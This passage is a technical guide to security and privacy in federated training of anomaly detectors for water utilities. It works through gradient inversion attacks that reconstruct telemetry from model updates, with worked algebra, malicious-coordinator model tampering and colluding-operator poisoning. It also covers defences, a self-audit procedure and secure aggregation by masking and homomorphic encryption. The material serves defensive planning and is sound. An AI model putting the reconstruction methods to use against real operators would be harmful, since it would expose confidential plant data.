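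The claim is much weaker for the coordinator and the shared model, which all ten utilities rely on. If each utility trains its own detector, an attacker who learns to evade one may have to start again at the next. With a shared detector, the same method may work at all ten. The attacker can also steal a copy of the detector from the least protected utility and test attacks on it offline until one no longer sets off the alarm.

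A detector trained on a central database and installed at every plant would have the same weakness. Federated and centralized training are both worse in this respect than each utility training alone. A utility can reduce the risk by retraining the shared model on its own data and running its old local detector alongside it, which also makes recovery after a breach easier.

### What each attacker can see and change

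Attackers are broadly either passive adversaries, who follow the rules but try to learn from what they receive, or active adversaries, who break the rules. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which uses these terms, notes that the privacy risk grows when several participants collude.

The table assumes a central coordinator and no secure aggregation. If there are regional coordinators instead, each has the central coordinator's powers over its own region. If utilities exchange model updates directly, each has some of those powers over its neighbours.

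| Attacker | What it can see | What it can alter | Step that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious coordinator, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives | Every utility's updates, by name, in every round | Nothing | Measuring what updates leak; hiding them from the coordinator |
| Malicious coordinator | The same, plus anything a specially altered model draws out | The model it sends out and the way it combines updates | Hiding updates; testing before use |
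| Compromised operator | Its own telemetry and every version of the shared model | Its training data, its update and its record count | Estimating the damage; choosing a rule for combining updates; checking updates and data |
| Colluding operators | Their own data, and the combined update of everyone else | Several updates at once, in a coordinated way | The same steps as for one compromised operator, plus hiding updates in a large enough group |
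| Network eavesdropper | Message sizes and times; the contents too if encryption is missing | Nothing by listening alone; messages in transit if it can also intercept them | Securing connections when running the federation |
| Recipient of the finished model | The model's parameters, or only its outputs | Its own copy | Limiting what the trained model reveals |
| Software supplier | Anything its software can read, possibly including raw telemetry | The training code at every site | Testing before use; controlling software changes |

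An honest-but-curious coordinator need not be a dishonest organisation. An intruder who quietly copies stored updates from its server has the same view.

A malicious coordinator can send each utility a different model. The utilities can detect this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the models they received through a separate channel, but this won't work if all ten receive the same altered model. Sites can also limit what the coordinator can start. In the current version of Garcia-Dias and colleagues' platform, an administrator at the hub cannot approve a project on a site's behalf. The deployment between Britain and Thailand used an earlier version, in which the approval roles were at the hub.

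Colluding operators can learn about others by subtraction, because every member receives the combined result. In the example of three utilities, suppose the two smaller ones collude and know the total number of records. They calculate

(10,000 × 3.5 − 1,000 × 2.0 − 3,000 × 3.0) / 6,000 = 4.0

which is exactly what the largest utility sent. Secure aggregation does not prevent this. Among ten utilities, nine would have to collude to isolate the tenth, but each additional colluder leaves fewer honest updates to hide among. Colluders can also coordinate their poisoning. REMINDER's *Detailed report on vulnerabilities of existing approaches to an array of attacks* (2024), from a European research project, describes attackers who train normally, average their updates and then shift that average in a harmful direction.

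The same project lists free-riding, a less hostile form of cheating in which a member saves effort by training on very little data or sending random noise, but still receives the shared model. Free-riding does more harm in a small federation, where each missing contribution matters more.

The recipients of the finished model include every member, any contractor who gets a copy, and any former member that keeps one. NIST warns that trained models are vulnerable even when the training process is completely protected. It therefore separates *input privacy*, which protects the updates, from *output privacy*, which limits what the trained model reveals. Secure aggregation provides input privacy but not output privacy.

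One bad release from the software supplier can reach all ten utilities, so the supplier deserves more attention than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. At the Thai site, an outside security contractor reviewed the platform before installation. Even an honest supplier may leave out important protections. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 had no stated security guarantee, while the other three offered combining rules designed to resist poisoning.

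### Deciding which attackers to plan for

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about attackers. NIST and the UK government interviewed winners of a UK–US competition on privacy technology about how designers choose one. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool said that researchers still lack a formal model for describing these different assumptions, which makes defences hard to compare. For example, two papers may both report that they stop poisoning, even though one assumes an attacker who adds random noise and the other assumes an attacker who can send anything.

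Michael Fenton of the company Trūata said that in most systems his team had seen, small flaws in the overall design could lead to privacy breaches. He blamed the habit of adding privacy features to existing systems to save time and money. A utility could make this mistake by installing the training software on a server that already stores telemetry and accepts remote logins from maintenance contractors. Encrypting the updates would not stop someone with a contractor's stolen password from reading the raw data.

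The interviewers admit that it is often hard to tell whether real attackers will be honest-but-curious or malicious. They advise identifying the most important attack risks for each deployment and checking that the threat model includes every capability those attacks would require.

For the ten utilities, that means starting with the harm and identifying who could cause it. Suppose the worst outcome is that an intruder drains a reservoir and the detector raises no alarm. A compromised utility, a malicious coordinator or the software supplier could each train the detector to ignore the signs, so a threat model limited to honest-but-curious attackers would leave out the main danger. If the utilities worry more about a rival learning their production figures, the first thing to examine is the coordinator's access to their updates.

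Contracts cannot replace this work. Kuo and colleagues note that a contract gives members a legal way to retaliate against an attack but adds no defence against one. It also does not bind an outsider who has taken over a member's computer. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) recommends treating threats from inside and outside the consortium equally, and using encrypted connections, strict identity checks and detailed access logs. However well the ten utilities know one another, they should plan for someone else to be in control of at least one member's machine.

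## Measuring what can be reconstructed from model updates

A coordinator that can read an operator's updates may be able to reconstruct the telemetry behind them. Some gradient inversion experiments have recovered every training record exactly, while others have produced only noise. An operator needs to know which experiments resemble its own federation, and then test its own updates. All the experiments described here are simulations, and nobody appears to have published an attack on updates from a working plant.

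### The exact leak in a fully connected layer

Simple detectors and forecasting models often begin with a fully connected layer, which consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more parameter, the bias. Suppose the inputs are a tank level of 0.2, a valve position of 0.5 and a pump speed of 0.9, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A neuron with weights w_1, w_2 and w_3 and bias b computes

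z = w_1 × 0.2 + w_2 × 0.5 + w_3 × 0.9 + b

The neuron's *error signal* is the rate at which the model's error would rise if z rose. Suppose it is 0.4. If w_1 rises by a small amount, z rises by 0.2 times that amount, so the slope for w_1 is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The slope for the bias is simply 0.4, because z rises by as much as b does. The update therefore contains

weight gradient = (0.08, 0.20, 0.36)

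bias gradient = 0.4

Dividing the first by the second gives the original record, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). To do this, the coordinator needs no knowledge of the plant and almost no computing power.

Training on several records at once makes this harder. Suppose the batch also contains the record (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), with an error signal of 0.1. It adds (0.06, 0.01, 0.03) to the weight gradient and 0.1 to the bias gradient, so the ratio becomes

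(0.14, 0.21, 0.39) / 0.5 = (0.28, 0.42, 0.78)

The reconstruction is 80% the first record and 20% the second, because the first supplies 0.4 of the total signal of 0.5. Training usually averages the gradients instead of adding them, but that halves both parts and leaves the ratio unchanged. The mixture matches neither record, yet it looks like a plausible reading, and the attacker cannot tell from the numbers alone that it is false.

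Batching protects some records less than others. A model that has learned normal operation makes its largest errors on unusual records, so a pump failure could dominate the update computed from a batch of otherwise routine readings. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Home Applications Using Gradient Inversion Algorithms* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) similarly found, in simulations of household metering, that extreme values were prone to leak, as were data from small batches and short training.

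A large batch does not protect a record if a neuron responds to that record alone. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which sets a neuron's output to zero whenever z, the neuron's weighted input plus its bias, is negative. A record that makes z negative therefore contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in a batch of 50 makes z positive, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives an exact copy of that record.

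Replacing the first layer with a convolutional one, which slides a small set of weights along the input, does not reliably prevent the leak either. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) extends exact recovery to convolutional layers, including those that use ReLU.

### Guessing the data until the gradients match

When the ratio gives only mixtures, an attacker can search for the data instead. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, trace this method to Zhu and colleagues in 2019. The attacker starts with random data, calculates the gradient that the data would produce, and adjusts the data repeatedly to bring that gradient closer to the one the operator sent. In symbols, the attacker looks for the inputs x and targets y that minimise

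D(gradient of the guess, gradient received) + λ × R(x)

D measures the distance between the two gradients, R penalises implausible guesses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues used straight-line distance and no penalty. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the gradients and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which let them reconstruct larger images.

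The search fails when different data produce the same gradient. Take the earlier one-parameter model, which predicts the rise in a tank's level from its net inflow. Suppose the parameter is 0.2, the inflow is 20 litres a second and the level rises by 5 millimetres. The model predicts 4, and the gradient of the squared error is

2 × (4 − 5) × 20 = −40

An inflow of 10 with a rise of 4 also gives 2 × (2 − 4) × 10 = −40, so an attacker cannot tell the two cases apart by searching. If the model also has a bias, currently zero, its gradient is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 in the true case and −4 in the other. The attacker can then recover the inflow as −40 / −2 = 20 and the rise as 4 + 2/2 = 5. Extra parameters give the attacker extra equations, and even one can be enough to recover the data.

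### Recovering electricity readings

The closest published evidence for utilities comes from electricity forecasting. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that forecast the next day's consumption from one day of readings. They used two public electricity datasets, one of them from London smart meters, and a proprietary one. They also tested whether the method worked on other data by attacking models that forecast two days of air quality from five days of readings.

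The attacker is an honest-but-curious coordinator that receives a FedSGD gradient from one batch. It knows the model, the loss function and the batch size, and it has some similar data of its own. In the experiments, that data came from another part of the same dataset. This favors the attacker, because a real coordinator might have only public load profiles.

The error measure runs from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 2 for a useless one. For each reading, it is twice the absolute difference between the true and reconstructed values, divided by their sum. If the true reading is 0.50 kWh and the attacker gets 0.45, the error is 2 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.105, so an error of 0.1 means that a reading is off by about 10%. The table shows the average errors for the input readings when the batch held a single record.

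| Model | Electricity 370 | London smart meters | Proprietary electricity | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.000002 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.000002 |
| Simple convolutional | 0.002 | 0.00008 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Temporal convolutional | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.509 |

For the fully connected model, the attacker reconstructed the household's data for the day almost exactly. A version of the 2019 attack was enough, with an error of 0.004 or less on all four datasets.

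The temporal convolutional network is harder to attack because it has more layers and randomly switches off some neurons during training, but it still protected only half of each record. Its last layer was fully connected, so algebra like that in the tank example recovered the readings for the forecast period with an error of about 0.000002 or less. In the electricity datasets, the forecast period covers a full day of consumption.

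Larger batches made the inputs harder to reconstruct. When the attack on the temporal convolutional network made no assumptions about what electricity data look like, increasing the batch size from one to four raised the input error from 0.081 to 0.554 on Electricity 370 and from 0.208 to 0.777 on the London data.

Much of that protection disappeared when the attacker assumed that consumption repeats from one day to the next. At batch size four, penalising guesses that broke the daily pattern cut the error from 0.515 to 0.163 on Electricity 370 and from 0.603 to 0.467 on the London data. These are best cases for the attacker, because Meijer and colleagues tuned the penalty by comparing reconstructions with the true readings, which a real attacker could not do. Four is also a very small batch. However, any electricity company knows about the daily pattern.

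Recurrent networks, which process readings one at a time and carry a running summary forward, resisted the attack best. The type in this study, the gated recurrent unit, keeps some information and discards the rest at each step, so many different input sequences can lead to the same summary. When the whole model was recurrent, the attack could not recover detailed readings even at batch size one, but it still recovered the trend, which can be sensitive because it may show that a household is away. When only the first part was recurrent and the last layer was fully connected, the readings for the forecast day remained vulnerable.

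These models each handled a single series of readings. A detector for the SWaT test plant takes in 51 signals, so a window of 60 time steps would contain 3,060 values, compared with 96 in a London record. An attacker who matches gradients therefore has far more values to recover. But an autoencoder is trained to rebuild its own input, so the attacker does not have to find a separate target.

### When the coordinator alters the model

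*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies tables of numbers, where an attacker cannot judge a reconstruction by looking at it. Its attack lets the attacker identify which recovered records are genuine. It assumes that a malicious coordinator can change the model's parameters but not its structure, and that each operator computes one gradient over all its records every round.

The coordinator gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron activates only for records whose weighted sum exceeds its own threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons, after correcting for scale, leaves only the contribution of records that lie between their thresholds. If there is just one such record, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it exactly. If there are several, the coordinator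 places more thresholds in that interval in the next round.

To tell a single record from a mixture, the coordinator also changes the last layer every round, which changes the error signals. In the earlier example, signals of 0.4 and 0.1 gave the mixture (0.28, 0.42, 0.78). If both signals were 0.3 in the next round, the ratio would change to (0.40, 0.30, 0.60), showing that it came from a mixture. A single record gives the same ratio whatever its error signal. The published test makes this comparison algebraically for several intervals at once.

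On US census records, with a three-layer fully connected network, Diana and colleagues' attack recovered all 2,048 records in a client's dataset by round 11 and confirmed them in round 12. An earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 genuine records after four rounds, but mixed them with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not identify. The newer attack also recovered a whole dataset of house sales, but rounding errors prevented complete recovery of smartphone motion data.

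Local training made the attack less effective but did not stop it. The team repeated the census test with FedAvg on 1,024 records and ran the attack for 30 rounds. The table shows average results for some settings, arranged by the number of local steps the client took per round.

| Local steps | Passes over the data | Batch size | Genuine records recovered | False records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 512 | 804 (78%) | 182 |
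| 4 | 2 | 512 | 863 (84%) | 116 |
| 8 | 1 | 128 | 560 (55%) | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 512 | 547 (53%) | 138 |
| 40 | 5 | 128 | 259 (25%) | 27 |

The learning rate in these runs was only 0.0001. A rate that small keeps the parameters close to where the coordinator put them, which probably helped the attack. Operators should therefore agree on the learning rate in advance and not let the coordinator change it.

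The main weakness of this attack is that the operator can inspect the model before training. In the census experiment without local training, all 1,000 neurons in the first layer had identical weights, and the weights in later layers were all between 0.01 and 0.02. Ordinary training would not produce such a model, and a short script could reject it. Diana and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose more realistic values for the later layers.

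*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a general check of this kind, which looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters before local training begins. It argues that such checks stop malicious gradient attacks from being a serious threat in practice. But it was published ten months before Diana and colleagues' attack, so it does not show that the check would detect that attack. These checks can protect an operator only if it inspects the parameters it receives before training on them.

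### The case that reconstruction is improbable

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It finds image reconstruction improbable in modern, high-performing networks when the coordinator is honest but curious. Most of the tests made the attack easier by using a single image and a single training step and giving the attacker the correct label.

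Of five modern networks for classifying full-size photographs, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure. Adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction from Swin-T almost entirely to noise. Three object-detection networks all resisted reconstruction in their normal training mode.

Small design choices had large effects on whether training data could be reconstructed. Two versions of an older network, ResNet-18, differed only in the order of operations inside each block, but only one leaked data. Leakage seemed to depend largely on normalisation layers, which rescale the data inside the network. In training mode, some of these layers use the average and spread of the current batch, which ties the gradient to the unknown data in a complicated way. In inference mode, they use stored values. One of the object detectors, YOLOv8-nano, resisted reconstruction in training mode but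 leaked data in inference mode.

The study has clear limits, most of which it acknowledges. It tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers with a generative model trained on similar data. It warns that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones that leaked. It also leaves open whether its findings apply to other kinds of data.

That last limit affects the paper's opening case. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project did not continue. Valadi and colleagues present this as an example of the harm that uncertainty about the risk can cause. But the pilot used tabular data, so their results on images do not show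 that the authority was wrong.

Even for images, the conclusion applies only to attacks that match gradients. Valadi and colleagues set aside attacks that solve for the data directly, because these typically require the server to alter the model. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) has since introduced a direct attack that works without altering the model. From one FedSGD round, a passive attacker recovers 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 and can confirm which recoveries are correct. An attacker who can alter the model recovers more than 90% of batches of several hundred.

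The attack borrows from codes that recover data lost in transmission. The decoder finds a sum with only one unknown, solves for it, subtracts the result from the other sums, and repeats. The two papers need not contradict each other, since gradient matching can fail on a network whose layers still allow an exact solution. But an operator can no longer assume that an unaltered model and a batch of 100 are enough to prevent reconstruction.

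### Why the results differ

The type of data explains part of the gap. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and an attacker has to get most of them roughly right before anyone can recognise the picture. A day of half-hourly meter readings has 48 values, which follow a daily pattern.

Telemetry windows may be unusually exposed to attacks that reconstruct training records exactly. Diana and colleagues describe earlier attacks of this kind, in which a passive coordinator recovers batches of up to 200 records, provided that each record has more values than the batch has records. They consider this condition impractical for tables, which have few columns, but a window of 3,060 plant readings would easily satisfy it. Nobody seems to have tried these attacks on plant data, so an operator should include one in its own tests.

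Batch size matters most when the attacker has to match gradients. Guo and colleagues derive an error bound with a term that grows with the square root of the batch size. Their proof assumes a search with a single smooth minimum, which real networks do not have, but their experiments show the same tendency. A batch of all 2,048 records gave no protection against Diana and colleagues' altered model.

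Local steps make both kinds of attack harder. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary FedAvg with several local steps is enough by itself to resist gradient matching. The census results show that this conclusion does not hold when the coordinator alters the model.

How long a model has been trained and how complex it is also affect how much can be reconstructed. Guo and colleagues found that gradients from different records become more alike as training proceeds, which makes the records harder to tell apart. The first rounds are therefore usually the most exposed, including those after the federation restarts training from scratch. Complexity had an even larger effect in their tests. A single image sent through the larger network, ResNet-50, was harder to reconstruct than a batch of 64 sent through ResNet-18. A water utility's detector may be much smaller than either network.

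The results also depend on what each team allowed the coordinator to do. Guo and colleagues regard attacks that alter the model as impractical because clients can detect them. They advise users to check each model on arrival, train in larger batches with several local steps, and choose complex networks without sigmoid activation functions, and they say that users who do all this need not worry about current attacks. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2025, but a check on arrival cannot detect Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack, which does not alter the model.

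### Reshaping the gradient

Some defences change the update before it leaves the site. The simplest are adding random noise, sending only the sign of each entry, and pruning, which sets the smallest entries to zero. They require little computation and no cooperation from the coordinator, but a defence that stops one attack can fail against another.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tested several defences on ResNet-18 networks with sigmoid activations, which are known to be easier to attack. They scored reconstructions for similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. On small photographs, pruning 90% of the gradient entries cut the scores of three older attacks from 0.38–0.47 to below 0.04. But CI-Net, an attack that uses a generative network, still scored 0.85, compared with 0.99 against no defence. On chest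 X-rays, a more elaborate defence called Soteria stopped the older attacks but did not lower CI-Net's score, which was 0.96 with the defence and 0.95 without it.

Meijer and colleagues found the same problem with electricity data. Pruning barely affected the attack on their fully connected model, leaving a reconstruction error of 0.011. Adding noise raised the error of their own attack to 0.593, but an attacker who had trained a network on gradients containing the same kind of noise reduced it to 0.222. An operator that tests a defence only against attacks designed for unprotected gradients will overestimate how well the defence works.

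Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the update still points partly in the gradient's direction. In one setting, noise almost five times the gradient's length reduced CI-Net's score to 0.24, while the model's accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.3%.

The paper also derives a differential privacy guarantee for the method, which is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the output. The proof assumes that no record's gradient exceeds a fixed multiple of the average gradient. An operator cannot rely on this assumption, because late in training the average can approach zero while individual records still have sizeable gradients. A coordinator could also weaken the protection by sending the same model 100 times to a utility that always trained on the same records. Averaging the replies would cut independent noise to a tenth of its original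 level.

Operators can also share something less directly connected to their data. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each operator has a second network that generates most of the detector's parameters from a private list of numbers. The operator shares only this second network, and keeps the list and the detector's last layer on site. The paper reports accuracy comparable to FedAvg. The design is too new for other researchers to have tested it much, and earlier defences looked strong until they faced attacks designed specifically for them.

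These methods can be useful extra protection, but they should not be the reason that an operator considers its updates safe to publish.

### Auditing an operator's own updates

An operator has an advantage over the attacker in testing for leaks: it knows the right answer. It can produce updates from old telemetry, attack them, and compare the results with the original readings. A small team with some machine-learning experience can do this before the operator joins, as follows:

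1. List the facts that would cause harm if they leaked, such as daily production, the tank level at which pumps start, or the time of a shutdown.
2. Copy the exact training settings. These include the model structure, the loss function, the batch size, the number of local steps, the learning rate and the mode of any normalisation layers.
3. Choose at least 100 random windows of normal operation and a separate set of unusual ones, such as faults and start-ups. Keep the test on an isolated machine, because a successful reconstruction is as sensitive as the original.
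4. Produce updates from an untrained, a partly trained and a finished model. Include a test with a single record and a single step, to confirm that the attack software works.
5. Run the ratio test on every fully connected layer that receives raw readings. Also count the neurons that respond to exactly one record in a batch, since each of these exposes its record.
6. Run a gradient-matching attack designed for time series, and at least one exact attack. Meijer and colleagues have published their code, and Valadi and colleagues' attack examples are in a public toolkit called LeakPro. Let the attacker know the plant's daily cycle and anything else that is public.
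7. Feed the local training software a deliberately altered model, with identical rows of weights in the first layer, and confirm that it refuses to train.
8. If the operator plans to use a defence, repeat the attacks with the defence switched on and give the attacker full knowledge of how it works.

Full attacks can take a long time, so Valadi and colleagues propose a faster screening test. It moves in small steps from random noise to the true record, checking at each point whether a step towards the record improves the gradient match more than a step in a random direction. If the random step is usually better, the gradient match does not guide an attacker from noise to the record. In inference mode, the random step was better in none of the trials for YOLOv8-nano, which leaked data, and in 91% for another detector, DETR, which did not.

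The screening test takes about 4,000 gradient calculations, while a single attack takes some 10,000 that each require more computation. The test could not separate leaky from resistant networks on full-size photographs, and nobody has validated it on telemetry. It also does not assess the risk from exact attacks. The calculations need double precision because the differences can be so small that ordinary precision makes a vulnerable model look safe.

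Reconstruction error can be low even when the update leaked nothing. Suppose a tank's level stays between 3.9 and 4.1 metres. Someone who has never seen an update can guess 4.0 and be within about 2.5% every time. The operator should calculate how well an outsider could do without the update, for example by guessing an average day, and count only the improvement over that as leakage.

The average error can also hide a serious leak. A reconstruction might get 50 signals wrong but estimate that a pump starts at 3.22 metres when the true threshold is 3.20, which gives an attacker looking for that threshold its value to within 2 centimetres. The operator should therefore check each fact on its list separately.

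| Result | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An attack returns exact windows | Anyone who reads the update can read the telemetry | Do not send readable updates with these settings |
| Reconstructions are clearly better than an outsider's guess | The update leaks approximate telemetry | Check the listed facts; use larger batches or more local steps and test again |
| Only the trend or average level is recoverable | Detailed readings resisted these attacks | Decide whether the trend is confidential |
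| No attack improves on an outsider's guess | These attacks failed with these settings | Keep treating updates as confidential, and repeat the audit after any change |

A clean result also has a statistical limit. If an attack recovers none of 100 randomly chosen windows, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300 windows for a plant that trains on 10,000. If it recovers none of 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3%, or 30 windows. Neither figure covers attacks that haven't been invented yet, so even an operator with a clean audit has good reason to hide its individual updates from the coordinator, as secure aggregation does.

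## Hiding each operator's update from the coordinator

The coordinator doesn't need to read any individual update, because federated averaging uses only totals. In the earlier example of three utilities, these are the weighted sum, 35,000, and the number of records, 10,000. Secure aggregation gives the coordinator those totals while hiding what each utility contributed. Operators can do this by adding random masks that cancel out in the sum, by encrypting their updates in a way that still allows addition, or by using a server whose processor prevents the server's owner from reading them.

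### Masks that cancel out

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, which was designed for phones. Every pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One operator adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out in the total.

Suppose operators A, B and C have the updates 12, 30 and 25 for one parameter. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 66. All three calculate modulo 100, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 100. They send

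A: 12 + 40 + 17 = 69

B: 30 − 40 + 66 = 56

C: 25 − 17 − 66 = −58, which becomes 42

The coordinator adds 69, 56 and 42 to get 167, which becomes 67. That is also the sum of 12, 30 and 25.

The coordinator can't learn anything about A's update from A's message alone. The message would also have been 69 if A's update had been 50 and its masks had added up to 19. Because the masks are random and the numbers wrap around at 100, every possible update is equally consistent with the message.

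Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers, so operators first convert them to whole numbers on an agreed scale. The modulus must be larger than any possible total, or the total itself will wrap around. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, use values of up to about 4.2 million and a modulus of about 4.3 billion, which leaves room for roughly a thousand participants.

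Operators usually use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on masks through the coordinator without revealing them to it. In a toy version, the public numbers are 5 and 23. Operator A picks the private key 3 and publishes 5³ modulo 23, which is 10. Operator B picks 7 and publishes 5⁷ modulo 23, which is 17. A then calculates 17³ modulo 23 and B calculates 10⁷ modulo 23, and both get 14. The coordinator sees only 10 and 17. With realistically large numbers, no known method lets an ordinary computer work out the shared secret from those.

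The shared secret seeds a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. In the example, the generator would turn 14 into the mask 40 for this parameter and a different mask for each of the others.

A malicious coordinator could defeat this protection by giving A its own public key and claiming it is B's. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a trusted registry of keys. Ten utilities can instead exchange fingerprints of their keys when they sign the contract.

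### Recovering from a dropout

Suppose A loses its connection after agreeing on masks but before sending its message. B's and C's messages add up to 98 instead of 55, the sum of their updates, because B subtracted 40 and C subtracted 17, and A never added those masks back.

To prepare for this, each operator splits its private key into secret shares and gives one to each of the others. A could hide its key, 3, as the value of the line 3 + 4x at x = 0. B gets the value at x = 1, which is 7, and C gets the value at x = 2, which is 11. Either share alone is consistent with any key, but together they determine the line and reveal the 3. Real protocols do this modulo a large prime and use a curve instead of a line when recovery should require more than two shares.

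When A drops out, B and C give the coordinator their shares of A's key. The coordinator recovers the key, recalculates the masks 40 and 17, and adds them to 98. The result is 155, which is 55 modulo 100.

This exposes A's update if its message was only late, because the coordinator then knows both the message and the masks and can compute 69 − 57 = 12. A malicious coordinator could also falsely claim that A had dropped out. Each operator therefore adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that one too. If A's second mask is 35, its message becomes 4, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 47 instead of 12. For each operator, the others release shares of the private key if it dropped out or of the second mask if it took part, but never both.

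A malicious coordinator might still tell some operators that A had dropped out and others that it had not. In the version of the protocol for malicious coordinators, operators sign the list of participants and check one another's signatures before releasing any shares. A high enough recovery threshold also helps. With ten operators and a threshold of six, the coordinator cannot collect six shares of each kind, because each honest operator releases only one kind.

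Operators that collude with the coordinator can release both kinds of share, so the threshold has to be higher. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend setting it above two-thirds of the operators if just under a third might collude. With ten operators, the threshold is seven and up to three can collude. To expose an operator's update, the coordinator would then need four shares of each kind from honest operators, or eight in all, but the seven honest operators release only one share each. The federation can also finish a round with three operators missing.

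The protocol protects privacy better than availability. A compromised operator can send malformed messages that make the others abort, and Bonawitz and colleagues leave identifying the culprit to future work.

### What masks cost

In a small federation, masking takes very little computation. With 500 clients and 100,000 parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues measured less than a second of computing time per client and two seconds on the server. When 10% of the clients dropped out, the server took 62 seconds because it had to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining one.

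Rajabi and Toorani simulated hospitals on a single computer, using a model with 60,034 parameters. With ten clients, eight training the model and two testing it, combining the updates with the 2017 protocol took about 0.1 seconds per round. This rose to 1.8 seconds with 40 clients and 8.1 seconds with 70. A newer design, in which each client shares masks with only a few others, cut the time with 70 clients to 0.5 seconds but saved almost no time with ten. Protecting the newer design against a malicious coordinator raised the time with ten clients from 0.09 to 0.26 seconds per round, and the masked messages and keys came to about 2.6 megabytes for the whole group.

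The newer design compares less favorably on total running time. A hundred rounds with ten clients took 6,309 seconds without secure aggregation and about 9,840 seconds with the newer design, an increase of 56%. Cryptographic calculations account for only about ten seconds of the increase, so most of the delay came from other parts of the software. An operator should therefore time whole rounds on its own system. The experiment included no deliberate dropouts, so it does not measure the overhead of recovering from them.

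### Adding encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets the coordinator calculate with encrypted numbers. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces the encryption of their sum. To encrypt a number m, an operator picks a random r and calculates

E(m) = g^m × r^N modulo N²

where g and N are public and N is the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying the encryptions of 12 and 30 gives

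E(12) × E(30) = g^12 × r_1^N × g^30 × r_2^N = g^42 × (r_1 × r_2)^N

which is an encryption of 42. The coordinator can do this for all the operators and return the encrypted total, but it needs the private key to read anything.

Operators must therefore trust whoever holds that key. If all ten utilities hold the same one, an intruder who steals it from any of them and also controls the coordinator can read every update. Giving the key to a separate party instead keeps it out of the utilities' hands, but they must trust that party not to collude with the coordinator. Threshold schemes divide the key so that several operators must cooperate to decrypt, which adds another exchange of messages.

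The study closest to a utility's needs is *A federated LSTM network for load forecasting using multi-source data* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, some of whom work for a Chinese grid company, simulated 13 European countries as operators on one machine and trained a recurrent network to forecast electricity demand. Without encryption, training took an average of 212.0 seconds per operator. Paillier encryption raised this to 218.2 seconds with a 256-bit key (a 3% increase) and 235.6 seconds with a 512-bit key (11%).

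A secure version would add much more time. Wang and colleagues encrypted only about half of the parameters, so encrypting all of them would roughly double the added time. The keys were also far too short. Anyone who can factor N can break Paillier, and researchers factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999. *SenseCrypt* (2025) reports that encrypting 10,000 numbers with Paillier took 3,926 seconds. Its encrypted numbers are 768 bytes long, which implies a 3,072-bit key, a realistic length. Faster software would help, but an operator should not plan around the 11% figure. The operators in the forecasting study also appear to share one private key.

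A newer scheme, CKKS, packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block but introduces tiny rounding errors. In the same comparison, it encrypted the 10,000 numbers in 0.026 seconds. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) puts the added computing time below 3.4%. *FedHENet* (2026), which tested homomorphic encryption with ten clients, reports less than 5% more computing time but 2.25 times as much data to send.

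Encryption's share of a training round depends heavily on how long the local training takes. In *FedBit* (2025), encryption on an ordinary processor took 52% of each 21-second round when training an image classifier. That share seems to contradict the figures above, but an extra 11 seconds would hardly matter to a utility that trains overnight.

Emmaka and Tran (2025) combine CKKS encryption with pairwise masks in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, so that each operator sends just one message per round. They simulated 50 clients on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with random numbers in place of real updates. For an update of 8,192 numbers, each client needed 0.43 seconds and sent 787 kilobytes, about 12 times the unencrypted size. The design keeps an update hidden as long as at least two operators do not collude with the coordinator. But it cannot yet handle dropouts, so one missing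 message would spoil the round.

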